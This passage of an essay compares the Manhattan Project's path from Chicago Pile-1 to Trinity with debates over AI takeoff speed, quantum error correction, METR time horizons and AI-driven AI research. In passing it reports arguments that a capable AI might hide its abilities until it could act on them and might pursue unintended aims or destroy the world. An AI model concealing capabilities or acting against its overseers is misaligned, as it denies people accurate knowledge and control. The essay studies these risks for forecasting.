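Yudkowsky also gave the step from chimpanzees to humans as an example of sudden change. It enlarged the brain about fourfold and led to language, science and spacecraft, while an earlier step of similar size, from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, had no such result. Astral Codex Ten scales this timeline to the history of AI. If the 500 million years of animal evolution correspond to the time since the Dartmouth conference that founded AI research in the 1950s, the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans correspond to about one year.

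Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so small changes could bring large gains that nothing had yet exploited. Companies would be trying to make AI useful from the start, and would pick up such gains as soon as they became available. This answers the chimpanzee example well, but it does not explain the bomb, because steady effort makes progress smooth only within the methods people have already found. Armies and chemists had wanted stronger explosives for centuries, and they still got 7,000 years' worth of progress in one jump, because the new energy source lay outside everything they knew how to improve.

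The nuclear precedent supports the case for a sudden jump in AI to the extent that some undiscovered method would work far better than scaling up known ones. Yudkowsky thought transformative AI would come from a discovery about how to make machines truly intelligent, just as the Hiroshima bomb came from a new idea rather than a bigger conventional bomb. Christiano asked why there should be any such discovery to make.

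### Four years before one

To make the disagreement testable, Christiano proposed a measure based on the world economy. He predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. World output was then doubling about every 25 years, or growing just under 3 per cent a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent. If Christiano was right, people would see several years of growth far faster than any in history before the most extreme changes. Astral Codex Ten reports that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

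Christiano would take a completed four-year doubling as strong support for his view, and a one-year doubling without it as a refutation. Before either happened, he looked for evidence in smoothly rising performance, such as that of chess programs, and in AI that was mediocre at improving AI before any was good at it. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near 5 per cent a year until a superintelligent AI killed everyone, so economic figures might never show a fast doubling. He gave more weight to sudden advances on particular problems, such as AlphaGo in the board game Go and AlphaFold in predicting the shapes of proteins.

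He also had reasons to think that progress could be smooth even if its effects were not. Regulators might delay self-driving cars for years, but an AI could destroy the world without their approval. A capable AI might also hide its abilities until it could act on them. Alexander offers a simpler illustration, in which an AI's effective IQ triples every year. A rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a minor paper, but a later rise from 66 to 200, at the same rate, transforms society.

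Nuclear history also shows a weakness in the test. The atomic bomb was Christiano's biggest exception, yet it would not have shown up on a graph of world output, and civil nuclear power grew slowly. A technology can overturn the military balance within three years and hardly affect economic growth. The test is therefore good evidence about economic takeoff but weak evidence about whether a single system or state could suddenly gain dangerous power. A four-year doubling of world output would show that Christiano's gradual world had arrived, but both men expected to see ordinary growth, with no such doubling, until late in the process.

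Alexander describes much of the exchange as "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's analogy with one of its own. Christiano could point to ships, computers and the Industrial Revolution, and Yudkowsky to the bomb, the first aeroplane and the evolution of humans. Either could cite the pile, depending on whether he looked at the minute it became critical or the years of work before and after.

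All of these positions reflect what was known at the time. Turing wrote when computers had a few thousand words of memory, and the participants in 2021 were arguing from GPT-3, a language model that could not carry out research. They could not observe how many further improvements an AI's work on AI would lead to, or how long each round would take. Fermi had measured k in 29 small piles before he built a large one, but in 2021 nobody had yet built even a small system in which AI improved AI.

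## 2025 and 2026: the comparison applied to quantum computers and present AI

By late 2026, AI systems were doing part of the research for developing new ones, and quantum computers had begun to correct their own errors. People in both fields compare their position with the years 1942 to 1945, but they disagree about which of those years their field most resembles.

### Quantum computers and the missing explosion

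A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could factor very large numbers, and so break much of the encryption that protects the internet. Sceptics ask for the largest number that anyone has factored this way, expecting the answer 15.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks this is the wrong test. In *Before we start on quantum*, a blog post of 7 April 2026, he compares it to dismissing the Manhattan Project as "hopelessly stalled in 1944" because it had not yet produced even a tiny nuclear explosion. He also mentions the Apollo programme in 1967, when nobody had travelled even a tenth of the way to the Moon.

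The project could not have worked up to Trinity through tiny explosions, because nothing explodes below the critical mass. Errors are a similar barrier in quantum computing. In December 2025 Aaronson noted that on several kinds of machine, an operation on two qubits now fails less than once in a thousand tries. Breaking 2048-bit RSA, a widely used form of encryption, takes billions of operations, so uncorrected errors would ruin the calculation almost at once. Until error correction works, progress shows up in lower error rates, not in larger numbers factored.

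The simplest form of error correction stores one bit as three copies and takes a majority vote. If each copy has a 10 per cent chance of flipping, the vote is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time, or 0.9 per cent with five copies. If each copy has a 60 per cent chance of flipping, a vote of three is wrong 65 per cent of the time, and adding copies increases the error rate. Extra copies help only when each copy's chance of flipping is below a threshold, which is 50 per cent here.

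Qubits are harder to protect, because a machine cannot copy them or look at them directly without disturbing them. It has to spread one "logical" qubit over many physical ones and check only whether groups of them agree. The checks are faulty too, which brings the threshold down to somewhere between 0.1 and 1 per cent, depending on the scheme. For the surface code, a well-studied scheme, the chance that an error survives each round of checks is roughly

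0.1 · (p / t)^((d + 1)/2)

where p is the error rate of the physical operations, t is the threshold, and d is the width of the square patch of qubits that holds one logical qubit. A patch contains 2d² − 1 qubits. To bring the chance down to one in a trillion, a machine whose p is half the threshold needs about 10,700 physical qubits for each logical one. If p is a tenth of the threshold, 881 are enough. The pile was similar: k passed 1 in July 1942, but a critical pile did not fit in a squash court until k had risen by several more hundredths.

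Google's researchers got below the threshold in 2024 with a chip called Willow. When they widened the patch from 3 to 5 and then to 7, the error rate fell by a factor of about 2.1 each time. This was much like Fermi's ninth exponential pile, which was too small to run but showed that a larger one would. In long runs of a simpler code, the researchers found that bursts of simultaneous errors, about once an hour, limited how much widening could help. Like the xenon at Hanford, the bursts could easily go unnoticed in smaller tests.

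### How close the machines are

Companies now announce a dozen or more logical qubits at a time, but the term covers very different degrees of protection. *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* (Ivezic, 2026) describes a machine that held 30 logical qubits in 80 atoms. Its code had a distance of 2, so it could detect a single error but not locate and repair it. *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (Quantum.world, 2026) reports that the company Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase ran an optimisation algorithm on 12 logical qubits made from 97 physical ones. They used fault-tolerant components but did not establish that the whole computation was fault-tolerant.

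Other results from the same weeks are stronger. *A new record in quantum error correction* (Hughes, 2026) reports a failure rate of 0.0005 per cent, or one in 200,000, on Quantinuum's Helios processor. *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) describes a calculation on 70 error-corrected qubits that would have taken ordinary supercomputers years. Microsoft and the hardware company Qolab have tried to standardise such announcements by setting four conditions for a scalable logical qubit. *Scalable Logical Qubits* (Ivezic, 2026) applies these conditions to ten studies.

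Breaking 2048-bit RSA would take well over a thousand logical qubits with far lower error rates than today's. Quantum computing therefore looks more like the Manhattan Project in the winter of 1942 to 1943 than in 1944. The principle works, but on too small a scale for the purpose. By 1944 the project had a pilot pile making plutonium by the gram and a production pile nearly ready.

The German record also exposes a weakness in Aaronson's comparison. Germany's programme, like the American one, had not produced a tiny explosion in 1944, but it really was stalled. An observer could have told the two programmes apart by their values of k and their stocks of uranium and graphite, but not by the lack of an explosion. This supports Aaronson's advice to look at the details of error correction, and for sceptics to say which part they expect to fail at scale. It does not show that quantum computing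 will succeed. Even a well-informed sceptic in July 1944 would have had good reason to doubt the plutonium bomb, since the gun design had just failed and implosion looked unpromising.

Quantum factoring should also arrive less abruptly than the bomb did, after a series of small successes that Trinity did not have. In November 2025 Aaronson called it a "live possibility" that a fault-tolerant machine would run Shor's algorithm before the 2028 American presidential election. He meant only that he could not confidently rule it out, and factoring 15 would count. After that he expects steady progress to more logical qubits and larger numbers, but he does not claim to know how fast.

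Outsiders may not see the later steps. Aaronson notes that Frisch published openly on fission in February 1939, but by March 1940 Frisch and Peierls were sending their estimate of a bomb's critical mass only through military channels. Aaronson expects people who calculate how large a quantum computer must be to break real encryption to stop publishing at some point too, and says they may already have.

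### What Fermi understood

In 2025 Yudkowsky returned to the pile to make a different argument from his earlier one about the speed of growth. He and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an essay on the book's companion website, uses the pile to explain what would make such work safe.

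By modern standards, Fermi's team took alarming risks. They built the pile in the middle of a city because a building meant for it elsewhere was behind schedule. Compton did not ask the university's president for permission, since the president would have had to refuse. James Conant, who chaired the National Defense Research Committee, reportedly turned white when he heard.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nothing went wrong at Chicago Pile-1 because Fermi knew the rules in advance. He knew that growth would begin at a k of 1, that delayed neutrons would keep it slow, and that this protection would end at a k about 0.65 per cent higher. He raised k to 1.0006 and stopped. Someone who knew only that bigger piles gave off more heat would have had no reason to stop there, and inspectors with rulebooks could not have provided that reason. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers are very far from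 being able to model their systems even a fraction as well. They add that if experts cannot agree on where the danger begins, that is a reason to do the science first.

They concede that Fermi could have been wrong. If some unknown effect had pushed k up to 1.02 as the neutrons multiplied, part of Chicago might still be uninhabitable. Nuclear engineers did meet such surprises. The Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954 was far more powerful than its designers expected, because a form of lithium they had assumed was inert reacted.

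The essay overstates one danger by treating the 0.65 per cent as the distance between a reactor and a nuclear explosion. A graphite pile pushed that far would have wrecked itself, but it would not have detonated like a bomb. The essay also leaves out some of the precautions, including the automatic and manual ways Fermi's team had to stop the reaction. These precautions were adequate because the team knew how fast the reaction would grow. A rod that takes two seconds to drop can stop a reaction that doubles in a minute, but it would be too slow if the reaction doubled in milliseconds.

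Understanding alone was not enough, however. Two Los Alamos physicists, Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, died after accidents with the same plutonium core in 1945 and 1946. Both knew what would happen if too many neutrons were reflected back into it, but in both cases a hand slipped. At Hanford, the reactor needed spare tubes to make up for the xenon that the physicists had not foreseen.

### Two replies

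Several years before the book, Martin and Halina started from the same premise in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* and reached a different conclusion. They argue that the Manhattan Project could rely on half a century of atomic and nuclear physics, whereas nobody understands the principles behind intelligence, so a crash programme for general AI would be a much riskier investment. They think AI is more like the electrical grid, which grew piecemeal, mostly in private hands at first, and had large but diffuse effects. On this view, there may be no single threshold that developers must predict correctly the first time.

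Their essay makes the wartime physics sound more settled than it was, since the physicists still had to measure k and discover the problems with xenon and plutonium-240. It also treats a lack of theory mainly as an obstacle to progress, but AI has advanced very quickly although nobody can explain in detail how the systems work. Fermi could hardly have built his pile by trial and error, so its builders understood it. AI developers can build systems before understanding them, which makes the warning from Yudkowsky and Soares harder to dismiss.

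A better answer to them is that Fermi relied on measurement as well as theory. He tested 29 small piles and extrapolated from the results. AI developers do something similar with scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power used to train it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) calls these laws highly predictive over a limited range, though it also cites cases where simple versions break down. But scaling laws do not predict whether a model will pursue aims that its developers never intended. Fermi could measure the quantity that determined whether his pile was dangerous, and nobody has yet found an equivalent quantity for AI.

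### Choosing a pile and a Trinity

Applying the 31 months to AI requires deciding which system corresponds to the pile and which event corresponds to Trinity. The table adds 957 days to several possible starting points.

| Counterpart of the pile | Date | 957 days later | What AI could do by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, the image classifier that revived neural networks | September 2012 | May 2015 | classify photographs about as well as people |
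| GPT-3 | May 2020 | January 2023 | answer questions fluently |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | July 2025 | complete some software tasks that take people an hour or two |
| OpenAI's "research intern" | September 2026 | April 2029 | not yet known |
| A model that trains a stronger successor without people | not yet | no date | not yet known |

None of the completed intervals ended in anything like Trinity. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) says that in early 2023 the best models had more general knowledge than any living person but did little better than chance on science questions that required reasoning.

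The term "research intern" comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, and means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI judged that it had reached this goal, and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If the intern corresponds to Chicago Pile-1 and the automated researcher to the Trinity test, the planned interval is eighteen months, compared with 31 for the original.

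Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, describes a later starting point, which Tang says the AI world has long accepted. On this view, AI becomes critical when a model can train a stronger successor without humans, and that successor then builds a stronger one still. By this definition, no AI has become critical yet. The process is also supposed to continue once it starts, although Hanford's first production pile stopped after it started.

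The length of the interval depends just as much on what counts as Trinity. If Trinity means the first result far beyond what any earlier machine could do, one candidate is a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which Genewein and colleagues list among the things the best AI can now do at great cost. The interval would then be about six years from GPT-3, or fourteen from AlexNet. If Trinity means artificial superintelligence, which they describe as more capable than large organisations of people, it has not happened. Martin and Halina point out that everyone at Trinity knew the bomb had worked, whereas researchers do not agree on how to recognise general AI.

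Of these starting points, a system that does AI research most resembles the pile, because its output goes into its successors much as plutonium from the piles went into the bomb. AlexNet and GPT-3 were important demonstrations, but they did not help build their successors in this way. Even so, the pile's date was a poor guide to how long other countries needed to make a bomb, and nothing suggests that a starting date would be a better guide for AI.

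### Twenty-nine doublings and nine

The history can also be used to compare rates of growth. Hanford's B Reactor reached 250 megawatts 795 days after Chicago Pile-1 ran at half a watt. That is 29 doublings of power in 26 months, or one about every four weeks. Counting from the pile's 200-watt run gives 20 doublings, or one about every 39 days.

For AI, the best-known measure is the time horizon devised by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, in which METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of mostly software tasks. For each AI model, METR then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people took. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes.

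*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers. At that pace, the horizon would double nearly nine times in 31 months, growing about 400-fold.

Watts and time horizons are not comparable units, so they cannot show that AI is growing more slowly than the wartime piles did. Power is a physical quantity, and a pile at 250 megawatts makes twice as much plutonium in a day as one at 125. Doubling a model's horizon from one hour to two does not double the work it does, because the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how much the model produces or how long it runs. METR found that on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and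 had mixed results on the rest.

Even on METR's own scale, doublings are not equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

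The tasks also leave out much of what researchers do. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of them useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures from real work inside two companies. At 80 per cent reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. These are estimates on METR's scale, not METR's direct measurements, but the gap is large enough to matter.

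Computing power is a closer match to reactor power in watts. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly gains of 1.5 times from cheaper hardware, 2.5 times from more investment and 3 times from better algorithms, then round the result down to a tenfold annual rise in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for software efficiency. By coincidence, this is also a doubling every 3.6 months. The wartime engineers knew how many megawatts they needed because they knew how much plutonium a bomb would take, but nobody knows how much compute, or how long a time horizon, would be enough for superintelligence.

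### The parameter r

For AI that improves AI, the closest counterpart to k is r, the returns to research effort on software. It is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives the simplest case, in which doubling the number of researchers doubles the efficiency and r is 1. Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, used r in 2025 to study what would happen if AI took over all AI research.

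Let C be the total research effort so far and A the efficiency of the software, so that A grows as C^r. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Twice the efficiency then means twice as many AI researchers, so effort is proportional to A:

dC/dt = c · C^r

where c is a constant. It follows that each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. With r at 1.2, each takes about 11 per cent less time than the last, and ten doublings take only as long as 6.3 would have taken at the initial pace. With r at 0.8, each takes 19 per cent more time, and ten take as long as 25 at the initial pace. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls the slowing case a "fizzle".

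Both k and r have a critical value of 1, but it means something different for each. A chain reaction dies out when k is below 1, whereas AI research continues but slows down when r is below 1. Neutrons multiply at a constant rate when k is above 1, as AI software does when r is exactly 1. When r is above 1, the growth rate itself rises until ideas, experiments or something else runs short.

Researchers also know r less precisely than Fermi's group knew k. The group could predict k to within half a per cent before it built Chicago Pile-1. Forethought's 2025 modelling gave a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2, so it did not settle whether r was above or below 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the disagreement among experts to flawed data and models.

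### What AI adds to AI research so far

The best evidence comes from inside the AI companies. METR examined internal Anthropic data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

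*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete, without help, 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours, but fail at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks related to running models. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

A twofold speed-up does not show that r is above 1. A subcritical pile with a k of 0.5 also doubles the stray neutrons it receives, but its reaction dies away if those neutrons stop arriving. AI that doubles the pace of human research may similarly be unable to carry on the research without people.

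In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who worked on Forethought's models, tries to work out what METR's findings imply about r. He divides the feedback loop into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He now thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed, and the third slightly stronger.

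The middle step is uncertain because researchers also need computing power for experiments. Progress sped up although the supply of computing power did not grow any faster. Davidson takes this to rule out the view that more labour is useless without more chips. But a shortage of chips may still slow progress later, and the benefits of some algorithms may appear only in larger training runs. He concludes that the evidence favours acceleration but "still could go either way". Even without an accelerating loop, he expects full automation to make progress two or three times as fast.

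Fermi could predict criticality because he measured the pile every night as it grew. A similar series of measurements for AI would show whether the speed-up keeps rising as AI takes over more of the work. Outsiders cannot yet plot such measurements for Anthropic because the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative to avoid helping competitors.

### A product at every size

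AI companies sell their systems at every stage of development, whereas the Manhattan Project had one customer and nothing to deliver until August 1945. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (word fragments) in late 2022, and that within three years a faster and better model cost about $0.04. Each model brings in money for the next, and users find out what it can do. Christiano expected gradual progress under these conditions, which the bomb did not meet.

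Martin and Halina also stressed that no AI project came near the Manhattan Project's budget. That gap has since closed, and Genewein and colleagues call present funding and computing power unprecedented. A programme on this scale no longer needs a wartime government's money, because investors and customers will pay for it.

Public sales show only part of the growth, however. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that the companies have stronger models than the ones they sell, and use far more computing power on them than customers can. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* adds that companies may use their best AI for AI research before using it to change the wider economy. Progress could then speed up before most people noticed. An AI company would still differ from the wartime project because it would already have released products to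 the public for years, but it might take its most important step in private.

### One step or several

Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, doubt that there will be a single moment like Trinity. They think a series of transformative changes across science and technology may be more likely than the familiar picture of one great change when human-level AI arrives. They describe four paths from human-level AI to superintelligence, several of which could happen at once: larger versions of the same systems, new kinds of AI, large groups of AI agents working together, and AI that improves AI.

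They question the shape of progress, not its speed. They expect a series because AI may keep accelerating after it reaches human level, though they say it may run into limits by the end of the decade. Growth that would become infinite on paper usually flattens into an S-shaped curve in practice, and they do not claim to know when AI's growth would flatten.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use nuclear history to show what a rapid series of events might feel like. If the events of the past century had taken ten years, about 200 days would have separated the discovery of fission from the first atomic test, and the bombing of Hiroshima would have come three months after the launch of the Manhattan Project. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. They worry that people and governments would still think and decide at the old speed. They expect research to accelerate less where experiments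 are slow or expensive, which was true of much of the work between the pile and the bomb.
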